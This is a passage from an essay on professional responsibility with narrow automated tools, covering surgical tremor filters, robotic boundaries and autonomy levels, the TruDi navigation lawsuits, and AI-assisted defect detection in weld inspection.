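where each ωᵣ is one of the fixed frequencies, and the weights aᵣ and bᵣ set the size and timing of that wave. The paper recommends frequencies between 7 and 14 Hz, spaced 0.1 to 0.5 Hz apart. At the widest spacing this gives about 14 frequencies and 28 weights. After each reading, the computer compares the estimate with the measured movement sₖ and corrects the weights:

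εₖ = sₖ − yₖ

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + 2μxₖεₖ

Here εₖ is the error, wₖ is the list of weights, and xₖ is the list of current sine and cosine values. μ sets how strongly each error changes the weights. The model adapts slowly if μ is too small and becomes unstable if it is too large.

So far the model covers only tremor, so the computer adds one more weight, a₀, to capture deliberate movement. This weight multiplies a constant instead of a wave. The waves fit the fast part of the movement, which leaves the slow part for a₀. The computer treats a₀ as the intended movement and the rest of the estimate as tremor. The paper also tests two more elaborate ways of correcting the weights, recursive least squares and a Kalman filter, and both estimated the recorded tremor more accurately than the existing methods.

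These tests used recordings of people resting their wrists on a platform, and the model's weights took about a second to settle. The results show that a computer can estimate ordinary tremor accurately, but they provide little evidence about sudden movements during an operation.

### How much filtering contributes

Surgical robots often combine filtering with scaling, which makes it hard to tell which of the two improves accuracy. Prasad, Prasad and colleagues (2004), in *Surgical robotics*, tried to separate their effects. Fifteen people with no surgical experience used a fine needle to puncture the centres of archery targets 0.5 to 2.5 mm across. With tremor filtering but no scaling, the robot was not significantly more accurate than ordinary keyhole-surgery instruments. With scaling of 2.5:1 or 7:1, it was clearly more accurate. Prasad and colleagues concluded that scaling accounts for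 most of the robot's advantage.

The experiment could have missed a benefit from filtering. It compared a robot with different instruments, not the same robot with its filter on and off, so some drawback of the robot could have offset the filter's benefit. Even the smallest target was 500 micrometres across, several times the size of most tremor. A surgeon putting a needle into a retinal vein less than 100 micrometres wide might gain much more from a filter than these novices did.

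Some newer systems reduce vibration without a tremor filter. In *Robotic Tele-Operation for Upper Aerodigestive Tract Microsurgery* (2026), volunteers used forceps to grasp six small bumps on a silicone model of the vocal folds. The forceps vibrated much less under robotic control than when held freehand. The paper attributes this to scaling the hand's speed and to the ability to lock the robot arm in place during a grasp.

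Active cancellation has also worked in a tool that the surgeon holds directly. *Micron* (MacLachlan, Becker and colleagues, 2011) describes a handheld instrument with a motorised tip. When the handle shakes one way, the tip moves the other way. The instrument reduced positioning error by 32 to 52% in tests summarised in *Advancements in robotic surgery for vitreoretinal diseases* (Nakao, Tadano and Sonoda, 2025). A later version removed about 90% of hand tremor in a pointing task, according to *Manipulator design and operation of a six-degree-of-freedom handheld tremor-cancelling microsurgical instrument* (Yang, MacLachlan and Riviere, 2015). The project's web page now lists the project as inactive, though researchers still use the tool in experiments.

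Micron's design also limits the effect of a fault. Its motors can move the tip only a small distance from the handle, so they cannot cancel a large movement of the surgeon's hand, even if the software mistakes it for tremor. A robot that holds the whole instrument does not have this built-in limit.

The rabbit experiments come closer to real surgery. Surgeons injected fluid beneath the retinas of 51 rabbits, either by hand or with a remote robot that had a tremor filter and adjustable scaling of up to 30:1. The needle tip shook by 29 micrometres with the robot and 115 by hand. The first attempt succeeded in 26 of 27 eyes with the robot and 13 of 24 by hand. The robot group caused bleeding in 1 eye, and the manual group in 7. Two surgeons did all the manual injections and two others did all the robotic ones, so differences in skill could explain part of the result. No group used the robot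 with its filter turned off.

Hoxha and colleagues controlled their comparison more tightly. Sixteen people (three retinal surgeons, six trainee eye surgeons and seven novices) moved an instrument to five targets inside a simulated eye, both by hand and through a robot that held the same instrument in the same entry hole. In the main trials, everyone reached all five targets both ways without injuring the retina or lens. But by the fourth attempt, the median time was 111 seconds with the robot, three times the 37 seconds by hand. The volunteers were still getting faster with the robot when the experiment ended.

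This experiment tested the interface, not a tremor filter, because the handle sent its positions to the robot unfiltered. The extra time came mainly from the robot's speed limit of 1.5 degrees per second, about a tenth of the speed of the fastest hand movements. Above that limit, the robot could not position the instrument accurately enough. Equal success does not show equal precision, because the task was easy enough for everyone to complete. The research team had also built the handle and the robot.

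In the study, motion-capture gloves showed no drop in finger tremor when people used the robot. Tremor rose in 10 of 13 people, though not by a statistically significant amount. By calculation, a tremor of 23 micrometres at the grip would shrink to 1.55 micrometres at the tip. The robot's 3:1 scaling accounts for a factor of three. Most of the remaining factor of five is leverage, since the hand holds the handle 100 mm from its pivot while the instrument tip is about 20 mm inside the eye. Most of a robot's steadiness can therefore come from scaling and leverage, which a surgeon can understand in advance.

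### Whether the surgeon still controls the movement

There is a good case that a filter gives the surgeon more control when the frequency of a movement reliably indicates whether it was intended, which is not true of some movements. If the surgeon wants the needle to stay still but the hand shakes, the filter keeps the shaking from reaching the needle, so the needle's position matches the surgeon's decision more exactly than it would with an unaided hand.

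Quick movements are one example. Nakao and colleagues point out that surgeons do most eye operations under local anaesthetic and must respond to sudden movements by the patient. If a patient jerks and the surgeon snatches the handle back, the needle with the 3 Hz filter completes only 63% of the withdrawal in 53 milliseconds and takes about 160 milliseconds to complete 95%. An adaptive filter need not add that delay to slow movements, but a snatch contains frequencies inside the tremor band, and the BMFLC's equations don't distinguish those from tremor.

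A filter can also block very small deliberate movements. The rabbit robot's filter works by size instead of frequency, and sends a new position only when the handle has moved more than a set threshold. Each surgeon's threshold is the 90th percentile of the errors their hand made on a simulator. A tenth of those errors were therefore large enough to get past the filter, while a deliberate movement below the threshold would not reach the needle.

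Direct evidence of lost deliberate movement is scarce. Hoxha and colleagues came across a hint of it when they used a 4 Hz low-pass filter to remove noise from recordings of manual work. After filtering, the instrument's path measured 82.7 mm, but its true length was 87.5 mm, so the filter had removed real movement as well as noise. Some of that movement was probably tremor, and the result doesn't show how much of it was intended. In a better test, surgeons would make specified small or quick movements through a filter, and researchers would compare the surgeons' hand movements with the instrument's.

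Surgeons may find it hard to notice such losses during an operation because they watch the instrument, not their hands. Under a microscope strong enough to show tremor, a missing movement of the same size could be visible, but the surgeon would see only that the needle had stayed still and might conclude that the hand had not moved far enough. The surgeon would then naturally push a little further. This is usually enough for slow work, and the surgeon keeps control of the result without knowing exactly what the filter did, but it does not help when the movement had to happen at once.

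Some interventions are much easier to notice than a tremor filter, which runs continuously and gives no signal when it removes something. The rabbit robot's software also stops the robot if the console sends a movement that looks too fast, and the surgeon must confirm before continuing. That interruption could come at a bad moment, but the surgeon knows about it.

Settings give the surgeon a different kind of control, but an adjustable cutoff like neuroArm's only offers a choice among compromises like those in the table. Where the console allows it, the surgeon could also switch the filter off and rely on scaling. At 5:1, a 100-micrometre tremor would move the tip 20 micrometres, just inside the 25-micrometre accuracy that some retinal injections require. At 2.5:1 it would move the tip 40 micrometres, so switching off the filter would not be realistic for those injections. A surgeon who has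 only practised with the filter on may not be ready to do without it mid-operation, whatever the scaling.

Engineers make most of the important choices before the surgeon sits down. For example, they set the rabbit robot's threshold at the 90th percentile. A higher percentile would block more tremor but also more deliberate movement. Reasonable people could disagree about that trade-off, and the best setting might differ between an injection, where the needle should hardly move, and an operation that needs many small strokes. It is fair to hold surgeons responsible for a setting they chose and understood, but harder to justify when engineers fixed the setting and the manual doesn't mention it.

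The effect of scaling is easier for a surgeon to predict than that of filtering, an advantage that accuracy figures do not measure. A surgeon who knows that the ratio is 5:1 can predict what the instrument will do with any hand movement the robot can follow. A low-pass filter's effect depends on how quickly the hand moves, and an adaptive filter's effect also depends on what the hand was doing a moment earlier. If scaling provides most of the benefit, as Prasad and colleagues found for their task, a hospital could make the robot easier to predict by choosing stronger scaling and lighter filtering.

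The surgeon normally meets the control condition for slow movements in plain view. Any real control over a sudden withdrawal comes earlier, when the surgeon chooses the settings and practises quick movements with them. If nobody told the surgeon about the delay or gave them a chance to practise, the first premise of the final-decision argument is false for that withdrawal, because the surgeon could not have withdrawn the needle in time, even though their hand made the last movement.

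### What reports of device failures can show

Robots can also fail in ways that have nothing to do with filtering. The FDA keeps a database called MAUDE, in which manufacturers, hospitals and others report problems with medical devices. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, collected its reports on the da Vinci, the robot made by Intuitive, from January 2015 to June 2025. They found 66,651 reports, against an estimated 15.9 million operations. For every 100,000 operations there were:

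- 420.1 reports in total
- 55.2 reports of injury
- 3.1 reports of death
- 21.8 cases in which the surgeon switched to another method
- 2.1 cases in which the team abandoned the procedure

Injuries and deaths made up about one report in seven, and most of the others concerned malfunctions.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 adverse event reports from 2000 to 2013, and *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises the results. Pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports. Electrical sparks accounted for 10.5%, instruments that activated unintentionally for 8.6%, and system or software errors for 5%. In about a tenth of cases the team had to interrupt the operation, usually to restart the robot or finish without it.

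If an instrument in good condition breaks without warning while a surgeon is using it correctly, the surgeon could not have prevented the break, even though they made the final decision to operate. The surgeon may still have a duty to find the fragment and deal with the injury, and can deserve blame for doing that badly.

However, the reports cannot establish how often this happens. A report records that someone connected a problem with a device, which doesn't show that the device caused the harm. An instrument may activate unintentionally because of a fault in the robot or because somebody pressed the wrong pedal. A patient who dies after a malfunction may have died of something else. Many problems also go unreported, and the number of operations is an estimate.

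Comparisons between robots have the same weakness. Hsieh and Huang found that the rate of reported injuries was 29.9 times higher for the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, than for the X and Xi models. The SP might be more dangerous, but surgeons might also use it for harder operations, have less practice with it, or report its problems more carefully. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients from the start, which would let researchers compare similar operations.

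A filter that suppresses a deliberate movement might never appear in such a database. The device would have worked as designed, so there would be no malfunction to report, and the injury would look like a surgeon's slip. To tell whether the filter or the surgeon caused it, an investigator would need a record of how both the hand and the instrument moved. The equipment for this exists. Hoxha and colleagues recorded the handle about 490 times a second and the robot 100 times a second on the same clock, and saved the settings for every session. With similar records from an operating theatre, an investigator could check whether the needle failed to follow when the surgeon pulled back in time.

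## Tools that steer or restrict what the professional can do

Some surgical robots keep an instrument inside a boundary set in software, which puts parts of the patient out of the surgeon's reach. A tremor filter changes the surgeon's movements before they reach the patient but doesn't limit where the surgeon can operate. Other tools don't restrict movement but show where the instrument is or where to take it, which can shape an operation almost as much as a boundary does.

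### Boundaries around a saw

A surgeon replacing a knee saws the ends of two bones so that the artificial joint will fit, and a cut at slightly the wrong angle can leave the knee unbalanced. *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance* describes a robot that helps with these cuts. The surgeon first plans the new joint's position on a computer. The robot then sets the plane and edges of each cut, and the surgeon moves the saw within them. If the saw is about to leave the permitted zone, the robot pushes back or stops the blade. Afterwards the surgeon measures the cuts with the navigation system and fits trial parts. If the knee is still unbalanced, the surgeon can recut the bone in steps of half a degree and one millimetre.

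Engineers call such a boundary a virtual fixture, or an active constraint. *A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* explains that the software tracks the tool while a person moves it. When the tool strays, the controller either applies a force that guides the hand back or cancels the command. Some fixtures keep a tool out of a region, and others guide it along a path. The spinal-surgery robot in *MINARO DRS* makes movements towards a target easier and movements away from it harder or impossible. Engineers have also used virtual fixtures in eye surgery and to steer catheters through blood vessels, according to *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*.

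Resisting a movement leaves the surgeon more control than blocking it. In a simple resisting fixture, the force grows with the distance past the boundary:

force = stiffness × depth

If the boundary has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a tool 2 mm past it meets a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. A determined surgeon can push through that force, but cannot move the tool past the boundary if the system cancels the command. The NAVIO, a handheld bone-cutting tool described in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, instead slows or blocks its cutting tip at the boundary. The surgeon can move the tool anywhere, but it cuts freely only where the plan allows.

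As long as the boundary is in the right place, these restrictions don't weaken the final-decision argument much. The surgeon approved the plan and loses only the ability to make cuts the plan had already ruled out. A carpenter who clamps a guide to a plank gives up the same freedom, and nobody thinks the carpenter is less responsible for the cut.

The boundary can be in the wrong place, however, if the robot makes an error in registration, the step that matches the plan to the patient's body. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that even sophisticated image-based systems commonly produce registration errors larger than is clinically acceptable. Robots typically carry out the plan without an independent check. If the registration is off by 3 mm, the robot resists the saw in bone that should be removed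 and lets it into bone that should stay. A surgeon who trusts the boundary may take the resistance as a sign of their own mistake.

Checking registration is hard for both software and people. One automated check that Cho and colleagues describe failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the application it was built for. In their own earlier work on robotic spine surgery, people looking at the images could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to verify the alignment. Measuring the finished cut may also miss the error if the navigation system relies on the same registration. Trial joint parts give a more independent test, but only after the cut, when the surgeon can remove more bone but can't put any back. The surgeon could have stopped sawing at any time, but may have had no way of knowing there was a reason to.

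### Levels of autonomy

A virtual fixture limits the surgeon's movements, while some other robots make the movements themselves. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for medical robots from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* presents a close variant of this scale, along with four functions that an international technical report uses to describe autonomy: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

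*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used an autonomy scale from 1 to 5 to classify 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves, steadies or limits an instrument | Controls it continuously | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a programmed action | Chooses the action and supervises | 4 |
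| 3. Conditional autonomy | Also draws up a plan for the patient | Reviews the plan and supervises | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a procedure largely independently | Intervenes very little | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs surgery alone | Takes no part | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still uses the same percentages (86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3). It gives suturing as an example of level 3 work, but none of the three robots sutures. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) agreed in *Surgery 4.0* in August that most robotic surgery is at level 1.

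Between levels 1 and 2, the surgeon gives up continuous control. A surgeon guiding a saw can correct the cut throughout, whereas one supervising a milling robot can mainly let it run or stop it. Stopping it helps only if the surgeon notices the error soon enough. If a cutter moves at 10 mm a second and the surgeon takes half a second to see a problem and react, it travels another 5 mm. Cho and colleagues note that errors of a millimetre can be catastrophic in this kind of surgery.

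At level 3 the robot draws up the plan and the surgeon decides whether to use it. The important decision now comes before the robot starts, and it is a real decision if the surgeon has the time and knowledge to judge the plan and can change it. The biopsy robot, for example, proposes a plan that the surgeon can customise. At level 4 the robot could also choose the plan, leaving the surgeon to monitor the robot, and at level 5 nobody monitors it. The first premise of the final-decision argument, that the professional makes the last decision and could have done otherwise, therefore becomes harder to defend with each level.

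Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every system it has cleared. By that definition, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. But a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches a monitor does not fit the definition. Lee and colleagues think that making the surgeon the final decision-maker may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones. They also found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though these included all three at level 3.

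A robot's autonomy level is a rough guide to how much control the surgeon has. Gumbs and colleagues put supervised bone milling at level 4 rather than level 3 because a machine, not a hand, removes the tissue. They give laser eye surgery the same rating and say that pacemakers effectively work at level 5 already. Lee and colleagues put the CORI, the NAVIO's successor, at level 1, together with robots that follow the surgeon's hand everywhere. To judge responsibility after an injury, it is more useful to ask what the surgeon could still have changed when things went wrong, and how much time there was to do it.

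### When software leaves only one option

Software can also narrow a person's choices by removing options from a menu. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked online volunteers to oversee a simulated delivery drone, a task that needed no experience with drones. The final sample was 274 people.

Each participant oversaw ten drone flights, shown as 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into a flight, the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and a sound alerted the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions selectable for one group and greyed out all but four, two or one for the other groups. In the first nine flights, it never greyed out the correct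 action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with a single action felt less responsible than those in any other group, by a margin far too large to attribute to chance. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with four or six. The one-action group also made more accurate decisions, and made them faster, while cutting the list from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. This may be because the AI removed the least suitable options first, which people might have rejected anyway.

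The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they rated the developer. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI in their summary, although their detailed results include a difference between the one-action and six-action groups. They conclude from the ratings that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, a being that can be morally responsible. They may be reading too much into the answers, since people also say that faulty brakes were responsible for a car crash.

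This experiment separates feeling responsible from being responsible unusually well, because nobody in any group could have prevented the tenth crash. People with six actions still felt more responsible for it than people with one. Some of the difference may have been reasonable, because people with more options also made more mistakes in the earlier flights and may have had those in mind when they answered. But nobody met the control condition in the final flight, so the difference in ratings does not reflect a difference in control over the crash.

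The feeling could still matter in practice, because someone who doesn't feel responsible may take less care. That is the danger in what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap. The study did not test whether people who feel less responsible take less care. Its participants were also not professionals, and no real drone could crash. A surgeon who has trained for years and will have to face the patient might feel responsible even with only one option.

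Because the ratings for two and six actions were similar, a designer might be tempted to add a second button that does nothing useful, so that operators feel responsible while the software makes the decision. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, they argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act. Their own experiment probably included one, the option to reject every action. Rejecting every action could not save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

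Faas and colleagues add that if software offered one suitable and one unsuitable action, it would be unreasonable to hold the overseer responsible. This goes slightly too far, because an overseer who knowingly picked the unsuitable action would surely be to blame. But they are right that an overseer adds nothing to safety by picking the suitable one. They also raise a more awkward problem for designers of human oversight. Performance in their study improved only when people had no meaningful choice left, so the human was there mainly to satisfy a rule.

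A surgeon may face something close to a pseudo-choice if the only alternative to a robot's plan is to abandon the operation with the patient already under anaesthetic. The surgeon has a real alternative if they can edit the plan, or if they have kept up the skill to finish the operation by hand.

### Steering by information

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where each instrument is in relation to the surrounding tissue during operations on the nose and sinuses, close to the base of the skull and the arteries that supply the brain. It does this by combining scans of the patient's head with tracking of the instruments. It does not hold or block any instrument. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic-language newspaper, compares it to a map app that helps a driver find the way without driving the car.

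In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a device that had been on sale for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon selects.

The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (9 February 2026) compared the reports the FDA received before and after this change. Before it, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the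 nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

The FDA had not confirmed any of these reports. They have the same weaknesses as the da Vinci reports, and the agency sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The figures also leave out the number of operations before and after 2021, so they can't show whether injuries per operation increased or surgeons simply used the device more.

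The two stroke patients sued. In June 2022, a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, operated on Erin Ralph, inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. A clot formed and she had a stroke. The same surgeon performed a similar operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. According to her lawsuit, a carotid artery "blew", and she had a stroke that day. Her suit also alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market after the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems, and that its goal was only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, including the one about the surgeon's warning. Acclarent paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi.

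Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to any of the alleged injuries. In Integra's view, the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using the device in operations where something went wrong.

Two Texas appeals courts have ruled on access to evidence, but neither decided what caused an injury. Before suing Acclarent, Ralph asked to question a company representative under oath. She wanted to find out whether the cause was negligence by the surgeon or by the doctor monitoring her nervous system during the operation, or a defect in the device. A trial court agreed, but the Fort Worth appeals court overruled it in June 2024. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) says Ralph had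 not shown why she needed the testimony before suing.

Asharq Al-Awsat reports that on 21 September 2026 Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals rejected Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted passages in lawsuit documents. The newspaper stresses that the decision concerned access to documents, and was not a finding against the company or evidence that its technology had injured anyone. Such documents may still show what the company knew about the system, what testing it did and what it told surgeons.

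### If the displayed position was wrong

If the screen showed a wrong position, the surgeon could still stop, withdraw or go another way at any time, so on a simple reading the first premise of the final-decision argument is true. But a surgeon who believes an artery is a safe distance away has no reason to stop. The case therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that the professional knows enough to judge the tool's contribution.

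According to Walker's opinion, Ralph's lawyer told the trial court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Even if the lawyer described the records accurately, that doesn't explain why the surgeon had no idea. The screen may have shown the instrument in the wrong place, or the surgeon may have misread a correct display. The lawyer also said the monitoring company's representative had indicated that its equipment seemed to be working properly.

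A surgeon can test a navigation system by touching the instrument to a landmark visible through the endoscope, the thin camera in the patient's nose, and checking whether the screen shows the instrument at that landmark. A large error would be obvious at once, but a smaller one might not be. Cho and colleagues' experiments on X-ray alignment suggest that people are poor at judging such errors by eye, although those experiments concerned the spine and pelvis. Registration can also be more accurate in one part of the surgical field than in another, so the displayed position could be accurate at a landmark near the nostril but wrong deep in the sinus, where the instrument may be out of the camera's view and the surgeon depends on the screen most.

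Surgeons can also allow for errors they can't see. If the screen shows an artery 4 mm away and the surgeon knows the display can be wrong by 2 mm, the artery is still at least 2 mm away. If the error can reach 5 mm and nobody has told the surgeon, the same 4 mm may not be enough, and the surgeon would have no reason to think the approach unsafe. The maker can usually measure that error better than the surgeon can.

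For this reason, the alleged 80% goal would matter a great deal if a court found the allegation true, though its importance would depend largely on what the figure measured. Mislabeling one structure in five creates a different danger from showing the instrument in the wrong place. The new features identify anatomy and suggest paths, but the device already tracked the instrument before they were added. If the screen shows the instrument in the wrong place, the error could come from the AI, the tracking or the way the team set up the system.

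If the surgeon warned Acclarent about unresolved problems, as alleged, then both he and the company knew of them before the operations. He could less easily say he had no reason to doubt the screen, and he had more reason than an ordinary user to check landmarks and keep a wide margin. A surgeon who had never heard of any problem and made the usual checks would have a much better excuse.

As with a tremor filter, investigators would need a record of the operation to tell these cases apart. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record which software version they used, what information it gave and how the surgical team responded.

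## Flagging possible defects for a human inspector

An inspector using a flagging tool still has the original X-ray or ultrasonic scan and can compare every mark with it, whereas a surgeon working deep in a sinus may have only the navigation screen to go by. If the argument that professionals remain responsible because they make the final decision works for any narrow tool, it should work for this one.

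### Looking inside a weld

Non-destructive testing means examining a part without damaging it. To X-ray a weld, a technician places a radiation source on one side of the metal and a film or digital detector on the other. A crack or gas bubble absorbs less radiation than solid steel, so it appears in a different shade from the metal around it.

In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends a pulse of sound, too high-pitched to hear, into the metal and records the echoes. Sound travels through steel at about 5.9 mm per microsecond, so the far side of a 30 mm thick plate returns an echo after about 10 microseconds. An echo after 5 microseconds probably comes from something halfway through the plate, such as a crack. Software can assemble thousands of echoes into a side view of the part (a B-scan) or a view from above (a C-scan).

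*Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the aircraft industry, a robot scans a wing cover in about 40 minutes. An inspector then needs about another 40 minutes to read the data if the part is sound, and an hour or more on top of that if it contains defects.

### From the scan to the signed report

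Assisted defect recognition is software that helps a person find defects in such data. ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021), which covers digital X-rays, distinguishes it from automated defect recognition, in which software accepts or rejects a part without an operator. An assisted inspection typically goes like this:

1. **Data capture.** The equipment scans the part and saves a record.
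2. **Model score.** The software gives each area a number, often between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles a defect.
3. **Threshold.** The software keeps the areas that score above a set value.
4. **Mark on the screen.** It draws a box around each of them.
5. **Disposition.** The inspector examines the marks and the rest of the record, and decides what each finding is and whether the part is acceptable.
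6. **Signed report.** The inspector records the findings and signs.

A correctly marked flaw is not always a reason to reject the part. Aircraft makers accept some delaminations, which are places where layers of carbon fibre have separated. Tunukovic and colleagues give size limits of 60 to 500 square millimetres, depending on where the flaw lies.

In one of ASTM's examples, the software puts a tick box beside each mark and won't record the inspection as complete until the inspector has ticked every box. This ensures that the inspector responds to every mark, but not that they consider it carefully, and it doesn't prompt them to check unmarked places.

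### Probability of detection

Large flaws are easier to find than small ones, which a single sensitivity figure doesn't show. Engineers therefore use a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. They run the inspection on flaws of known size, record each one as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve to the results. A common S-shaped curve has the form

chance of detection = 1 / (1 + (m/a)ᵏ)

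where a is the size of the flaw, m is the size that the system finds half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose m is 1 mm and k is 4. The system finds 6% of flaws 0.5 mm long, 50% of those 1 mm long, 94% at 2 mm and nearly 99% at 3 mm. Its sensitivity would be 94% on a batch of 2 mm flaws, but 72% on a batch split evenly between 1 mm and 2 mm. A maker could honestly advertise either figure, and an inspector who knew only the higher one would expect too much of the tool on small cracks.

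The curve relies on the assumption that one property, usually size, largely determines whether the system finds a flaw. ASTM notes that this lets engineers test with fewer flaws. ASTM considers plain sensitivity more robust when there are several types of defect or when another factor, such as varying contrast, strongly affects the result, but measuring sensitivity requires many flaws. In ASTM's example, a tool finds 90.5% of 250 test flaws, and the lower 95% confidence limit on its true sensitivity is 85.5%. The testers would need almost 3,800 flaws to narrow that margin from 5 percentage points to 1. Lindgren argues in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that engineers need such limits before they can use inspection results to judge risk or decide how long a part may stay in service.

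Engineers must also test a model on flaws that were not in its training data. A model can overfit, which means it fits its training examples so closely that it recognises those flaws but fails on new ones, and a test on the old examples would not reveal this. ASTM therefore tells developers to keep separate data for qualification, the formal test a system must pass before use. If they change the model because of a qualification image, they must move that image into the training data, because it no longer provides an independent test. ENIQ, a European network that writes inspection guidance for nuclear power plants, recommends blind trials using test data kept entirely apart from the model's development (*Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning*, 2021).

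Even new test examples may be too similar to the ones a classifier was trained on. The welding research organisation TWI trained a classifier to recognise agreed types of defect in three-dimensional X-ray scans of composite materials. TWI's *The Future of Defect Recognition?* (2024) reports an accuracy of 98.9% on those types. But the samples also contained unplanned defects, and the classifier could give wrong answers on these. TWI then built a detector that learns only from defect-free samples so that it can detect unforeseen types of defect.

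Unfamiliar data can also reach a model after it has passed its tests, for example when a factory changes its welding method. ENIQ expects false calls to rise first, because sound material gives the model far more opportunities for error than defects do. ENIQ therefore advises users to watch the false-call rate as an early warning.

### Ten thousand records

Suppose an inspection company has 10,000 records, each showing one stretch of weld, and 100 of them contain a defect. The company's tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-call rate of 5%. The tool flags 90 of the defective records and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound records, which is 495.

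The inspector therefore receives 585 flags, of which 90 (about 15%) mark real defects. Of the 9,415 records without a flag, 10 contain a defect.

Most of the flags are false because there are 99 sound records for every defective one. If only 10 of the 10,000 records were defective, the inspector would get 9 real flags and about 500 false ones. Laboratory tests can hide this problem. If half the records in a test set were defective, about 95% of the same tool's flags would be real.

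The company could change these numbers by moving the threshold. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows are invented but plausible alternatives.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-call rate | Defects missed | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 75% | 1% | 25 | 99 | 43% |

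Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 7 more defects and adds 990 false flags. If the inspector needs two minutes to check each flag, the false ones add 33 hours of work, or nearly five hours for each extra defect caught. That may be worthwhile for a steam pipe beside a walkway but not for a garden gate.

The inspector usually doesn't set the threshold. ASTM's guide covers only systems whose settings stay fixed after qualification, so an inspector who moved the threshold during a shift would be using a tool that nobody had qualified. ASTM says the right setting depends on whether the tool only draws attention to something unusual or produces output that the inspector must take into account. For nuclear plants, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) asks the parties to agree in advance on the types and sizes of defect to consider,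 and an independent panel then assesses the inspection against those requirements. That agreement limits how high anyone can set the threshold.

Safety engineers tend to choose low alarm thresholds because they want to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in most safety-related workplaces to this preference. Tunukovic and colleagues suggest letting inspectors adjust the tools themselves, which could build trust, though inspectors would need training to do it well.

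The choice of threshold affects who is responsible for a missed defect. At the low threshold, the tool would have flagged 7 of the 10 defects it missed at the middle one. If one of those 7 causes an accident, the person who chose the middle threshold contributed to it, even if the inspector should also have seen the defect. That person may have a good defence, since the low threshold would have overwhelmed the inspector with false flags, but they should be able to explain the choice.

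### Three levels of automation

Tunukovic and colleagues examined the effects of having software do more of the work of reading scans. They scanned two carbon-fibre parts of the kind used in aircraft, built by the manufacturer with 36 artificial defects, and analysed the scans with three models. The first, an autoencoder, learns to reproduce side views of defect-free material and marks any view it reproduces badly. The second, an object detector, draws boxes around possible defects in the view from above. The third analyses the full three-dimensional data and is much slower.

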